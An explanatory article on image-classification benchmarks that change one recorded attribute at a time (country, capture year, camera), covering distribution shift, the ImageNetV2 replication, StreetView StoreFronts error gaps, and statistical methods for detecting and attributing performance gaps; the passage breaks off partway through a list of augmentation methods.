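# Image benchmarks that change one recorded attribute at a time: country, capture year, camera

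## What changes between one photograph collection and another

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers test it on a benchmark, a shared collection of labelled photographs, and count how often it gets the label wrong. The result holds for photographs like those in the collection. Photographs from another country, a later year or a different camera may be unlike them, and the classifier may do much worse on them. Collections usually differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference causes the errors. Researchers have built a few benchmarks to find out. They train a classifier on photographs from one country or group of countries, one year and one camera system, and then test it on photographs that differ in only one of the three.

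### Training, testing and distribution shift

A modern classifier contains millions of adjustable numbers. Training runs labelled photographs through it in small batches and adjusts the numbers after each batch to make its predictions more accurate. A large enough network can memorise every training photograph, so a perfect score on those doesn't show that it can classify new ones. Researchers therefore test it on a test set, which consists of labelled photographs they held back from training. The test error is the share of these that the classifier gets wrong.

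The error rate measured on a test set is an estimate, and it becomes more precise with more photographs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the standard deviation of the estimate as at most √(0.25/n) for n photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the measured error is therefore within about one percentage point of the true error, at 95% confidence. For the difference between the errors on two separate test sets of that size, the margin is roughly 1.4 points at worst.

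The calculation assumes that the test photographs and the photographs of interest come from the same source. A collection of photographs x with labels y is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each kind of photograph occurs with each label. A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. No method can handle every possible shift. In the textbook's example, the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Statisticians therefore study restricted forms of shift, in which one part of the distribution changes and another stays fixed.

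Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of pictures, P(x), while the rule that connects a picture to its label, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a classifier might be trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons, where the drawing style is new but a cat is still labeled "cat".

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(y), while each class still looks the same. Many training collections have the same number of images in every class, but classes are not equally common in the world. Label shift can change a classifier's score even when the images are no harder or easier. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of healthy scans and 70% of diseased ones. Its accuracy is 82.5% on a test set where half the scans are diseased, and 92.5% in a clinic where one patient in ten is ill. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*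 (2023) makes the same point about accuracy in medical imaging. It adds that the usual decision rule, which picks the class with the highest predicted score, is also sensitive to the class mix, so a model needs recalibrating after such a shift.

The meaning of a label can also change, so that P(y | x) differs and the same picture gets a different label. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of an international project whose health centres use slightly different grading scales. A model trained on one centre's grades will seem to make errors at another, even when it does exactly what it was trained to do. Castro and colleagues see no clean statistical remedy, only the tedious work of relabelling.

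It is less obvious how to classify a change of camera. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts differences between scanners and differences between patient populations as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues separate the two by adding a third quantity, z, for the physical reality in front of the instrument, and treating the image as an imperfect measurement of it. They call a change in z, such as older patients, population shift, at least where the label is read off the image. If z stays the same and the instrument records it differently, they call the change acquisition shift. Their distinction seems more useful for photographs, because a change of country mostly alters what is in front of the lens, while a change of camera alters how the lens and electronics render it. A camera change is not always a pure covariate shift, because it can also change the rule P(y | x).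 For example, if a poor sensor blurs away the detail that separates two classes, the same blurred picture can belong to either.

Photograph collections that nobody designed for comparison differ in several attributes at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes two sets of skin photographs. One came from clinics in the United States, where staff used consumer-grade digital cameras, and the other came from a tele-dermatology service in Australia and New Zealand. The sets differ in device, country, patients, frequency of each disease and season. A drop in accuracy from one set to the other would not show which of these five differences were responsible.

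### From light to stored file

Camera differences arise at several stages of the capture pipeline, which turns light into a stored file using a lens, sensor, image signal processor and compression.

The lens determines how much light enters the camera. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a phone camera collects about two orders of magnitude less light than a typical single-lens reflex camera. The corners of the frame also get less light than the middle.

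The sensor sits behind the lens and is a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electrical charge. Each photodiode has a single colour filter over it, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. The filters differ between makes and models, so two sensors can record different values for the same red door. In low light the camera amplifies the signal, and the noise grows with it. Delbracio and colleagues report 1,024 tonal levels per pixel for a typical phone sensor, compared with 4,096 to 16,384 for a single-lens reflex camera.

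Three settings govern exposure. ISO sets how much the sensor's signal is amplified, shutter speed sets how long light comes in, and aperture sets the size of the opening. A high ISO adds noise, a slow shutter blurs motion, and a wide aperture blurs the background. Most cameras offer auto exposure, in which the camera chooses the settings. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, point out that manufacturers tune this choice to please people, and that settings that suit the human eye may not suit a classifier. They also stress that later processing can only work with the signal the sensor delivered.

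The image signal processor, or ISP, is the hardware or software that turns this raw signal into a viewable picture. It subtracts the small false reading that a sensor gives in total darkness, fills in dead pixels and brightens the corners. It then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the neighbouring ones (demosaicing). Next it compensates for the tint of the light (white balance), converts the picture to a standard colour space, reduces noise, redistributes bright and dark values (tone mapping) and sharpens the result. The order varies somewhat, and most current phones shoot a burst of frames and merge them. Many of the algorithms are proprietary. Delbracio and colleagues note that two manufacturers may buy the same ISP chip and tune it differently, each to get its own look. Manufacturers don't tune their ISPs for classifiers. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware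 Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, give this as their reason for building an ISP and training it jointly with the vision model.

Compression comes last, and *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) names JPEG as the most common format. JPEG rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds off their weights, which saves space but permanently loses fine detail. The earlier steps vary in how much information they lose. In the simulated pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), tone mapping and colour correction are reversible, so most of the distortion comes from noise reduction and demosaicing, and JPEG compression then adds more.

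### What the file remembers

A metadata attribute is a recorded fact about how an image was made, such as its country, year or camera model, rather than about what it shows. Many of these facts are stored in the image file itself, in a block of tags called EXIF. Cameras commonly record the date and time, their make and model, the shutter speed, aperture and ISO, and, if the owner allows it, the GPS position. EXIF may also contain some of the ISP's inputs. The 2026 framework reads each camera's white balance, black and white levels and colour matrix from it.

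Photo metadata records lens and sensor settings fairly well, but its record of the image signal processor (ISP) is incomplete. A tag may give the white balance, but the demosaicing and noise-reduction algorithms and the manufacturer's tuning are trade secrets, so the camera model has to serve as a proxy for the ISP's processing as a whole. Compression leaves traces in the file, but a website that resizes an upload compresses it again and may strip the tags. No tag describes the weather or a smear on the lens.

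The file has no place for other facts about a collection, such as how people chose which photographs to keep and how they labelled them. Castro and colleagues count both subject selection and the annotation process as background information that an analyst needs before drawing any causal conclusion from a dataset. An attempt to rebuild the best-known test set in the field showed how much these can matter.

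### ImageNetV2 and the drop nobody could name

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and for a decade it was researchers' main benchmark for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew candidates from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, from a similar upload period, and paid crowd workers to mark which ones showed the class. For each image they computed a selection frequency, the share of workers who marked it. They then chose ten images per class, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original.

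"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" found that every classifier it tested was less accurate on a new test set than on the original, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom in vision, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These models date from 2018 or earlier, so their absolute accuracies are out of date, but the cause of the drop is still a puzzle.

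Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. The first is sampling luck, which explains about one point with 10,000 images. The second is what they call the adaptivity gap. Researchers may have fitted their models to the original test images by tuning against them for years. If this were the main cause, later models, which had more tuning, should have gained less on the new set than on the old. Instead, they gained about 1.1 points on the new set for each point on the old. Recht and colleagues concede that this check would miss a penalty that was equal for all models. The remaining explanation is the distribution gap, some systematic difference between the old images and the new.

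A further experiment used two more test sets, drawn from the same pool of candidates under stricter rules about selection frequency. All the images had correct labels. Accuracy was 2.1 points above the original ImageNet figure on the set with the most frequently selected images, 3.2 points below it on the middle set, and 11.8 points below it on the matched set. The choice of images alone therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, with no deliberate change of camera, place or period. The paper does not establish why the less frequently selected images were harder, but lists object size, photographic filters and unusual poses among the possible causes.

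Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that much of the drop in accuracy came from the way the images were matched. Ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is, so some images score too high by chance. The unfiltered Flickr pool probably held more doubtful images than ImageNet did, so high-scoring Flickr images were more often lucky ones. They were therefore probably harder to recognise, on average, than the ImageNet images they were matched with.

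They checked this by measuring selection frequency again, with 40 workers per image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, whereas the first measurement had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. If the mechanism is right, noisier measurements should also widen the accuracy gap. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

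After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained. The exact figure depends on the correction method. Reweighting the images by the new readings left 5.7 points, and a standard statistical adjustment reduced that to 4.6. Even the largest of these estimates is slightly less than half of the original drop, so there is little doubt that the bias inflated it. The classifiers still fail on the same images, but the correction attributes most of the drop to a cause that no EXIF tag could have revealed. The remainder may be due to a harmless-looking distribution shift or to years of tuning, and the study could not separate the two.

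Recht and colleagues matched the source, the upload period and the workers' votes, but they did not hold the camera or the country fixed, so even their careful replication could not show whether cameras, years or places had hurt a model. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) made the point more generally in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They wrote that existing robustness datasets vary time, camera, location and other factors "simultaneously in unspecified ways", and that this had made it hard to settle the competing theories about why classifiers fail.

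They addressed this by using metadata to sort the photographs. One of their new datasets, StreetView StoreFronts, takes its training photographs from one group of countries, one year and one camera system. Each test set is a one-attribute split, which changes one recorded attribute and keeps the others at their training values. A reference test set contains held-out photographs that share all the training values. The gap is the difference in error or accuracy between the two test sets, in percentage points. Unrecorded attributes may also differ between them, so reading the gap as the effect of the changed attribute requires further conditions.

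## What a one-attribute comparison can establish

The gap on a one-attribute split shows how many more errors the classifier makes on one set of photographs than on the other. Saying that the camera or the year caused the gap is a further claim, which can be false even if the gap was calculated correctly.

### The gap and its causal reading

Take one trained classifier f and leave it unchanged. Let A be the attribute that differs, with value a in the training photographs and a′ in the shifted test set. Let R be the other recorded attributes, which keep their training values r. The loss ℓ is 1 when the classifier labels a photograph wrongly and 0 when it labels it correctly. The gap is

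G = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | A = a′, R = r] − E[ℓ(f(x), y) | A = a, R = r],

where E is the average over all photographs that meet the conditions after the bar. An average of zeros and ones is an error rate, so G is a difference between two error rates. In the camera split of StreetView StoreFronts, for instance, a is the newer camera system, a′ is the older one, and r is North America in 2019.

The causal claim is about the difference between the classifier's error on a set of storefronts and the error it would have made if the other camera had photographed the same storefronts. G equals this difference if no unrecorded factor that affects the error changes along with the attribute, each class makes up the same share of both test sets, and the annotators applied the same labelling rule to both.

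Statisticians call an unrecorded factor of this kind a confounder. Suppose a mapping company uses its old cameras on rural roads. The old-camera photographs then show village shops, the metadata don't record that the shops are rural, and G combines the effect of the camera with the difficulty of village shops. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) reports a possible confounder in Google Street View, the source of the StoreFronts photographs. At places in five US cities where annotators had marked no redevelopment, the pictures became sharper by 0.09 standard deviations a year, as well as brighter and higher in contrast. A split by year could pick up that improvement along with any change in the shops, unless the camera label captured it.

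What counts as a confounder depends on the question. For a company that wants to use the classifier abroad, shop signs in another language are part of the change of country, but for a researcher measuring the effect of foreign architecture, they are a confounder. The effect of a camera is easier to define, because someone could in principle swap the camera and leave the street as it is.

Even when G is known exactly, different causes could have produced it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give an example with a model that predicts a number y as φ·x. In one version x is a noisy copy of y, and in the other y is a noisy copy of x. If the average of the original variable moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the model's mean squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both versions. The two versions have different correct explanations, but the size of the change cannot distinguish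 between them.

### Metadata, paired capture and rendering

The easiest way to keep the other factors constant is to select photographs by their metadata. This gives large test sets of real photographs, but the two sets being compared show different scenes, and selection can match them only on recorded attributes.

Paired capture means photographing the same scene with two or more devices or settings. The pictures then show the same object with the same correct label, so the class mix, the labelling rule and most unrecorded facts about the scene cannot differ. The light may still change between exposures, and two lenses seldom frame a scene identically. Paired capture takes work, so these test sets tend to contain fewer scenes, often ones the researchers arranged themselves.

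The third option is to process or render a single image in two ways, for example by compressing it more strongly or adding synthetic fog. Only the operation differs between the two versions. The result applies to the real world only as far as the operation resembles what a real camera or real weather does.

Tan used several of these designs side by side to test vision-language models, which answer written questions about images in words. The models scored street photographs from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as safety and greenery. When only the location stayed fixed, the scores for two consecutive photographs of an unchanged street differed by 0.80 points on average. Scores for two different places in the same city differed by 1.19. But scores for the same photograph saved at two JPEG quality settings, 88 and 92, still differed by 0.52 points, and reordering the twelve questions changed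 the scores by 0.53. A researcher who fixed only the location would have attributed variation to the street or the weather when it arose largely in the scoring.

To test the effect of the camera, Tan rendered each of 40 panoramas through a narrow and a wide virtual lens and asked a model whether the street had physically changed between the two views. The model reported a change in 23 of the 40 cases, although both views showed the same scene at the same instant. When the two views had the same framing, apart from a small misalignment, it reported a change in 2. This is strong evidence that field of view affects the model's answers, but the test doesn't measure the effect of sensors or image signal processors, because both views came from the same stored panorama.

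Rendering also makes it easy to exaggerate a disturbance. Tan applied sixteen families of synthetic disturbance to 150 photographs and compared their strengths with conditions in a large annotated collection. In the model Tan tested most fully, nine shifts in score were larger than the model's noise, and all nine occurred at strengths outside the range Tan had matched to the collection. Because these are scores rather than classification errors, the sizes of the shifts do not carry over to a classifier, though the ordering of the designs probably does.

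### When only the class mix changes

Label shift can produce a gap on its own. In an invented example, a classifier mislabels 10% of bakeries and 40% of pharmacies, whichever camera took the picture. The reference test set contains equal numbers of both, so the total error is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. The shifted test set contains 20% bakeries and 80% pharmacies, which raises the total error to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the change in label proportions.

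Reweighting by class removes the gap in error between the reference set and the shifted set. Each photograph in the shifted set gets a weight equal to its class's share of the reference set divided by that class's share of the shifted set, which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a bakery and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a pharmacy. The weighted error is 25%, the same as on the reference set.

Both the class mix and the difficulty may change. Suppose the old camera also raises the error on bakeries to 12% and on pharmacies to 45%. The total error on the shifted set is then 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 45 = 38.4%, a gap of 13.4 points. Reweighting reduces the error to 28.5%, which leaves a gap of 3.5 points that is not due to the change in class mix.

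Reweighting requires every class in the reference set to occur in the shifted set, and the error rate is unreliable for a class with only a few pictures there. It corrects the proportions between classes but not differences within a class, so if the old camera photographed mostly small, cluttered pharmacies, the remaining 3.5 points still include the effect of the clutter. It also cannot correct for a change in the labelling rule, since it takes the labels as given. To check the labels, the same annotators can relabel a mixed sample from both sets without knowing which set each picture came from.

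### Harder photographs or unfamiliar ones

The gap as defined above uses the training distribution's own test set as its reference. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out a weakness in this choice. The shifted photographs are unfamiliar to the model, but they may also be harder for any model. Their example is finding wheat heads in photographs of fields in Europe and North America. Farmers in some regions sow more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart, so even a model trained on those fields would make more mistakes there.

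Write e(s→t) for the error of a model trained on photographs of kind s and tested on kind t. The gap then splits into two parts:

e(a→a′) − e(a→a) = [e(a→a′) − e(a′→a′)] + [e(a′→a′) − e(a→a)].

When a classifier makes more errors on a kind of photograph it wasn't trained on, the gap has two parts. The first is the extra error from training on the wrong kind. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds when each is tested with a model trained on that kind. In an invented example, a classifier trained on new-camera pictures misclassifies 15% of new-camera pictures and 25% of old-camera ones, while a classifier trained on old-camera pictures misclassifies 22% of the old-camera ones. Only three of the ten percentage points then come from unfamiliarity. The other seven may reflect detail that the old camera never recorded, which more training on old-camera pictures would not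 recover.

Koh and colleagues call the comparison in the first bracket test-to-test, because the second model is both trained and tested on the shifted distribution. A fair comparison needs as many labelled training photographs from the shifted distribution as the first model had from the original one, and none of the ten WILDS datasets has that many. Where they could, Koh and colleagues used a version that needs fewer shifted photographs, called mixed-to-test, in which these replace only part of the training set. On the wheat task, the mixed model reached 63.3% accuracy and the original model 49.6%. Both figures are for shifted photographs, so crowded fields cannot explain the 13.7-point gap. A model trained only on shifted photographs might do better still, because the mixed model has to learn both kinds of field.

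The remaining references leave the difficulty of the test photographs uncontrolled:

- Train-to-train is the ordinary reference test set. Koh and colleagues accept it where a dataset has many interchangeable sources, such as camera traps, and chance decides which of them go into training.
- A random split shuffles all the photographs together and draws new training and test sets from the pool.
- An average reference compares a model's accuracy on its worst group with its accuracy over all groups.

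The gaps in WILDS are a little too small because Koh and colleagues tuned each model's settings on a separate validation set that was itself shifted, which slightly lowers the reference accuracy. They also kept only datasets with large drops in accuracy. An appendix lists others they left out because the shift didn't cause a large drop, including street scenes for self-driving cars, split by location. The ten gaps are therefore a poor guide to how much a typical shift lowers accuracy.

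A company deciding whether to use a classifier on photographs from old cameras mainly needs to know its total error on them. Someone trying to reduce that error also needs to know how much of it arises because the photographs are harder to classify and how much because they are unfamiliar to the classifier.

### How small a gap a test set can detect

If two independent test sets have n photographs each and error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap between the rates is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). If both rates are close to p, this is roughly √(2p(1 − p)/n). A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

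That threshold is too low for planning an experiment. If the true gap were 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall below the threshold in half of repetitions. Detecting a gap in 80% of repetitions requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest detectable gap is about 2.8·√(2p(1 − p)/n). This formula gives the values below, in percentage points.

| Photographs per test set | Error near 10% | Error near 25% | Error near 50% |
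|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The StoreFronts test sets contain 10,000 photographs each and may well miss a gap of one point. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a plan for experiments on AI agents, uses the same formula with an effective sample of 400 to 550 and gives a smallest detectable effect of 8 to 10 points. An earlier draft of the plan was too optimistic and put it at 4 to 5.

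Paired photographs can give a much more precise estimate of the difference in error rates than unpaired ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the standard error of the difference between two language models that answer the same questions, and the same formula applies to one classifier tested on photographs of the same scenes from two cameras. The paired standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2·SE₁·SE₂·ρ), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. A scene that is hard to classify from one camera's photograph is usually hard to classify from the other's, so ρ is positive and the standard error shrinks.

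When each outcome is either right or wrong, only scenes whose outcome differs between the two cameras contribute to the accuracy gap. Let b be the number of scenes that the classifier gets right with the training camera and wrong with the other, and c the number with the reverse result. With n scenes in total, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. It compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level.

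In an invented example, a model is tested on 1,000 scenes, each photographed with the training camera and with another camera. Its error is 22% with the training camera and 25% with the other. It gets 60 scenes wrong only with the other camera (b) and 30 wrong only with the training camera (c). The paired standard error of the three-point gap is 0.94 points and McNemar's statistic is 900/90 = 10, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. With two independent sets of 1,000 photographs and the same error rates, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and the same gap could easily be chance.

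All these formulas assume that the photographs, or the pairs, are independent. Ten pictures of one street from one drive share the weather and perhaps a dirty lens, so they carry less information than ten pictures from ten drives. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. In Tan's data, the errors for streets that the camera cars photographed in the same months had a correlation of only 0.06, but that kept the standard error of a district's average change from falling below about 0.2 points. Averaging more streets therefore could not make a change smaller than about 0.6 points detectable.

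In every one-attribute split, the standard error leaves out variation between values of the attribute and between training runs. A test set from one new country may have thousands of photographs, but its standard error only measures how precisely they estimate the error in that country. It does not measure how much the error would vary from one new country to the next. Training runs can also differ widely. On the tissue slides in WILDS, accuracy at an unseen hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs. To draw conclusions about a training method rather than one trained model, researchers also have to repeat the training.

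### Changing more than one attribute

A one-attribute split measures each change against the training values and never tests two changes together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the error is 20% at the training values, 30% after a change of country and 22% after a change to an older camera. If the effects add up, photographs with both changes should have an error of 32%. The real figure might be 45%, because the older camera blurs the lettering that the classifier uses when buildings are unfamiliar, or it might be 30%. The separate increases of 10 and 2 percentage points would be the same in either case.

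The difference between the real joint error and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction:

I = e(both) − e(country) − e(camera) + e(neither).

The interaction is 45 − 30 − 22 + 20 = 13 points in the first case and −2 points in the second. A factorial design measures it by testing every combination of attribute values. StoreFronts has two country groups, three years and two camera systems, which make twelve combinations, and its five test sets cover five of them.

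The extra test sets in a factorial design also make the estimate of the camera's effect more precise, because the effect can be measured once for each combination of country and year and then averaged. With four test sets of n photographs each and error rates near p, the standard error of the interaction I is √(4p(1 − p)/n), about 1.4 times that of a simple gap, so an interaction has to be about 1.4 times as large as a gap to be detected. Some combinations may not exist, such as photographs taken in 2015 with a camera released in 2018.

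Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested combined changes in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They used datasets whose images carry several attribute labels, such as CelebA, a collection of face images with 40 labels each. For each chosen attribute, they introduced one of three faults into the training data: some values were rare, some were absent, or the attribute was correlated with the class. They then combined these faults across two or three attributes. They trained over 100,000 models, using 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test sets.

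Jeon and colleagues found that combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones. But when one shift was much harder than the others, the easier ones tended to add little, so adding up the gaps measured for each shift separately would overstate their combined effect. The study combined different kinds of shift rather than every value of country, year and camera, so it gives a reason to expect recorded attributes to interact but doesn't measure how large those interactions are.

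### Dividing a gap among causes

Several methods start from a gap that is already there and try to divide it among possible causes. The simplest of them separates a change in the inputs, P(x), from a change in the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, noticed that the relation can only be compared on inputs that occur in both distributions. They therefore define a third, shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the training distribution P and the target distribution Q. Its density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). With R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the average loss on an input x under each distribution, the gap becomes

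(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term is large if the target contains more of the inputs that were hard in training. The middle term comes from a change in the relation between input and label. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. To estimate the terms, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which distribution an input came from. They then give the most weight to inputs that the classifier has trouble assigning to either distribution.

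Cai and colleagues tried this on census data, with a model that predicted whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of a point or less, so most of the loss came from the changed relation between the inputs and employment. The researchers knew why, because they had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. With education included, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An analyst who didn't know about the omission would have learned that something was missing but would have had to guess what it was.

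With images, the method has to compare features, the list of numbers that a network computes from a picture, so its diagnosis depends on the features as well as on the pictures. Cai and colleagues applied it to two satellite-image models that each lost about seven points of accuracy on later pictures. For the model with ordinary training, the method attributed nearly all the loss to changed features. The other model had learned features that look alike in both periods, and the method attributed most of its loss to a changed relation between features and labels.

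The method also fails if the second classifier can tell old-camera from new-camera pictures every time, because the two sets then have no overlap and so no shared distribution. Cai and colleagues allow other quantities in place of x, including metadata or the label. Using the label makes the method a check for label shift.

Zhang and colleagues divide the gap more finely, using a causal graph, a diagram that shows which variables directly influence which. They attribute a share of the gap to each changed mechanism, where a variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. The shares can depend on the order in which the mechanisms change. In the invented example with bakeries and pharmacies, changing the class mix first adds 9.0 points, and the old camera then adds 4.4. If the camera changes first, it adds 3.5 points and the class mix then adds 9.9. Zhang and colleagues use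 the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each contribution over all orders. It assigns 3.95 points of the 13.4-point gap to the camera and 9.45 to the class mix.

The method depends on strong assumptions. The analyst has to know the causal graph and observe every variable in it, the mechanisms have to change independently of one another, and anything that occurs in the target must also be possible in the source. In a synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues gave the method a graph with the arrow between input and label reversed, and it divided the change between both mechanisms in that graph. They say such an answer may still be meaningful, but the true graph gives one that is easier to interpret. The method can be useful when the graph is correct. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, it attributed 29.5% of the loss in performance between two US regions to patients'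 ages, a difference that the researchers had partly created themselves. After they added older patients to the training data, the loss shrank by 36.6%.

For photographs, the graph often has only two nodes, image and label. Zhang and colleagues used such a graph for tissue slides from five hospitals and attributed most of the drop to changes in the images. This makes a change in the labelling rule a less likely explanation, but it doesn't separate the effects of scanner, staining and patients, which are all part of the image node.

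Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, tested the approach on brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis. The scans came from four centres, and seven annotators outlined the lesions. When they trained on one annotator and tested on another, the method attributed 7.4% (± 8.9) of lost overlap with the correct outline to annotation and 1.6% (± 7.1) to image acquisition. When they changed the imaging centre instead, it attributed 6.5% (± 9.1) to acquisition and 2.6% (± 5.8) to annotation. The method gave the larger share to the right cause both times, but every spread is wider than its average, so a single attribution from a dataset of this size could easily favour the wrong cause. Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that some of the share given to the other cause is real, because different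 annotators may have labelled different cases.

Later methods still need outside knowledge. *ShapShift* (2026) reviews existing methods and finds that they either rely on assumptions about causes, the form of the shift or the subject matter, or give only a coarse division. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the coarse division into inputs and relation, then looks for subgroups with a large loss, since a small average loss can hide a serious one in a small subgroup. An expert must first decide the smallest group and the smallest loss worth finding.

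## Storefronts and clothing: splits cut from recorded metadata

If a large collection has good metadata, a researcher can create one-attribute splits just by selecting photographs from it. Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets this way in 2020. StreetView StoreFronts (SVSF) sorts photographs of shops by country, year and camera. DeepFashion Remixed sorts photographs of clothes by how each garment appears in the frame.

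### Building the storefront sets

A StoreFronts classifier takes a picture of a shop front and returns the type of business. There are 20 types, including bakery, bank, dentist, gas station, hotel, pharmacy, storage facility and religious institution. The researchers merged some types that look alike, such as drugstores and pharmacies.

The pictures come from Google Street View. The researchers located the storefronts with an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds in a photograph, and cropped the pictures to those boxes. Machine-learning models and human annotators then labeled each storefront with the business type from its Google Maps listing.

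The training set contains 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with what Hendrycks and colleagues call the "new" camera system. The reference test set has 10,000 more of the same kind. Four shifted test sets each change one value: the year to 2017, the year to 2018, the country to France, or the camera to the "old" system. The researchers don't name either camera or describe how the two differ.

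The paper's main text gives 10,000 pictures for every test set, but a list in the appendix gives 8,195 for the camera set and 9,788 for France. The appendix also calls the shifted camera "new", which is probably a mistake, since the main text and the results both call it old.

It is unclear from the description whether the same shop can appear in both the training set and a test set. If a shop in Ohio is in both the 2019 training set and the 2017 test set, a network that has memorized it would classify it correctly despite the change of year. Memorization can't help in this way with a shop in France. It is also unclear whether the Maps listings date from the same time as the pictures. If they are more recent, some 2017 pictures have the wrong label. For example, a bakery that has since become a phone shop would be labeled a phone shop, and the network's correct answer would be marked wrong.

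### The gaps and their margins

The main results are for ResNet-50, a standard image network from 2015 with about 25 million adjustable numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues published only its error rates, so the intervals below come from the standard-error formula for independent test sets of 10,000 pictures each.

| Test set | Error (%) | Gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 27.2 | | |
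| Old camera | 28.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| 2017 | 27.7 | 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 |
| 2018 | 28.3 | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.3 |
| France | 56.7 | 29.5 | 28.2 to 30.8 |

The gap for France is 29.5 ± 1.3 points, too large to plausibly come from sampling error. The network still does much better on French shops than random guessing, which would be wrong 95% of the time with 20 types.

The camera gap is 1.4 ± 1.2 points, so the interval barely excludes zero. With the smaller test set from the appendix, the margin grows to 1.3 points. The published error rates are also rounded to a tenth, so the true difference between them could be as low as 1.3, and the interval would then reach zero. If the camera made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2.7% of the time. That passes the usual 5% test, but the table has three small gaps, and testing all three raises the chance of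 a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by three, and the camera gap then fails. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the old camera raises the error slightly.

The intervals for both year gaps include zero, but the year may still have an effect. If the true gap for 2018 were 1.1 points, test sets of this size would detect it only about four times in ten. Reducing the margin of error to half a point would require about 61,000 pictures in each test set.

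Each of the four gaps is an error rate minus the same reference error of 27.2%. If the reference pictures are a little easy, all four gaps are a little too large, so the three small gaps aren't independent evidence. The differences between the three small gaps are also within the margin of error. The old camera's error is 0.9 ± 1.2 points above the 2017 error, so the results don't show that a change of camera matters more than a change of year.

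These intervals do not account for variation between training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues report one figure for each training method, with no spread over repeated runs. If the camera gap varied by even one point from run to run, a single measurement of 1.4 points would be weak evidence of a real gap. The gap for France is so large that ordinary variation between runs could hardly remove it.

### Training on distorted pictures

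The researchers also tried data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. They tested four kinds:

- Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor close to 1.
- Style transfer repaints the picture in the style of an artwork.
- AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as moving the picture sideways or reducing its number of tones.
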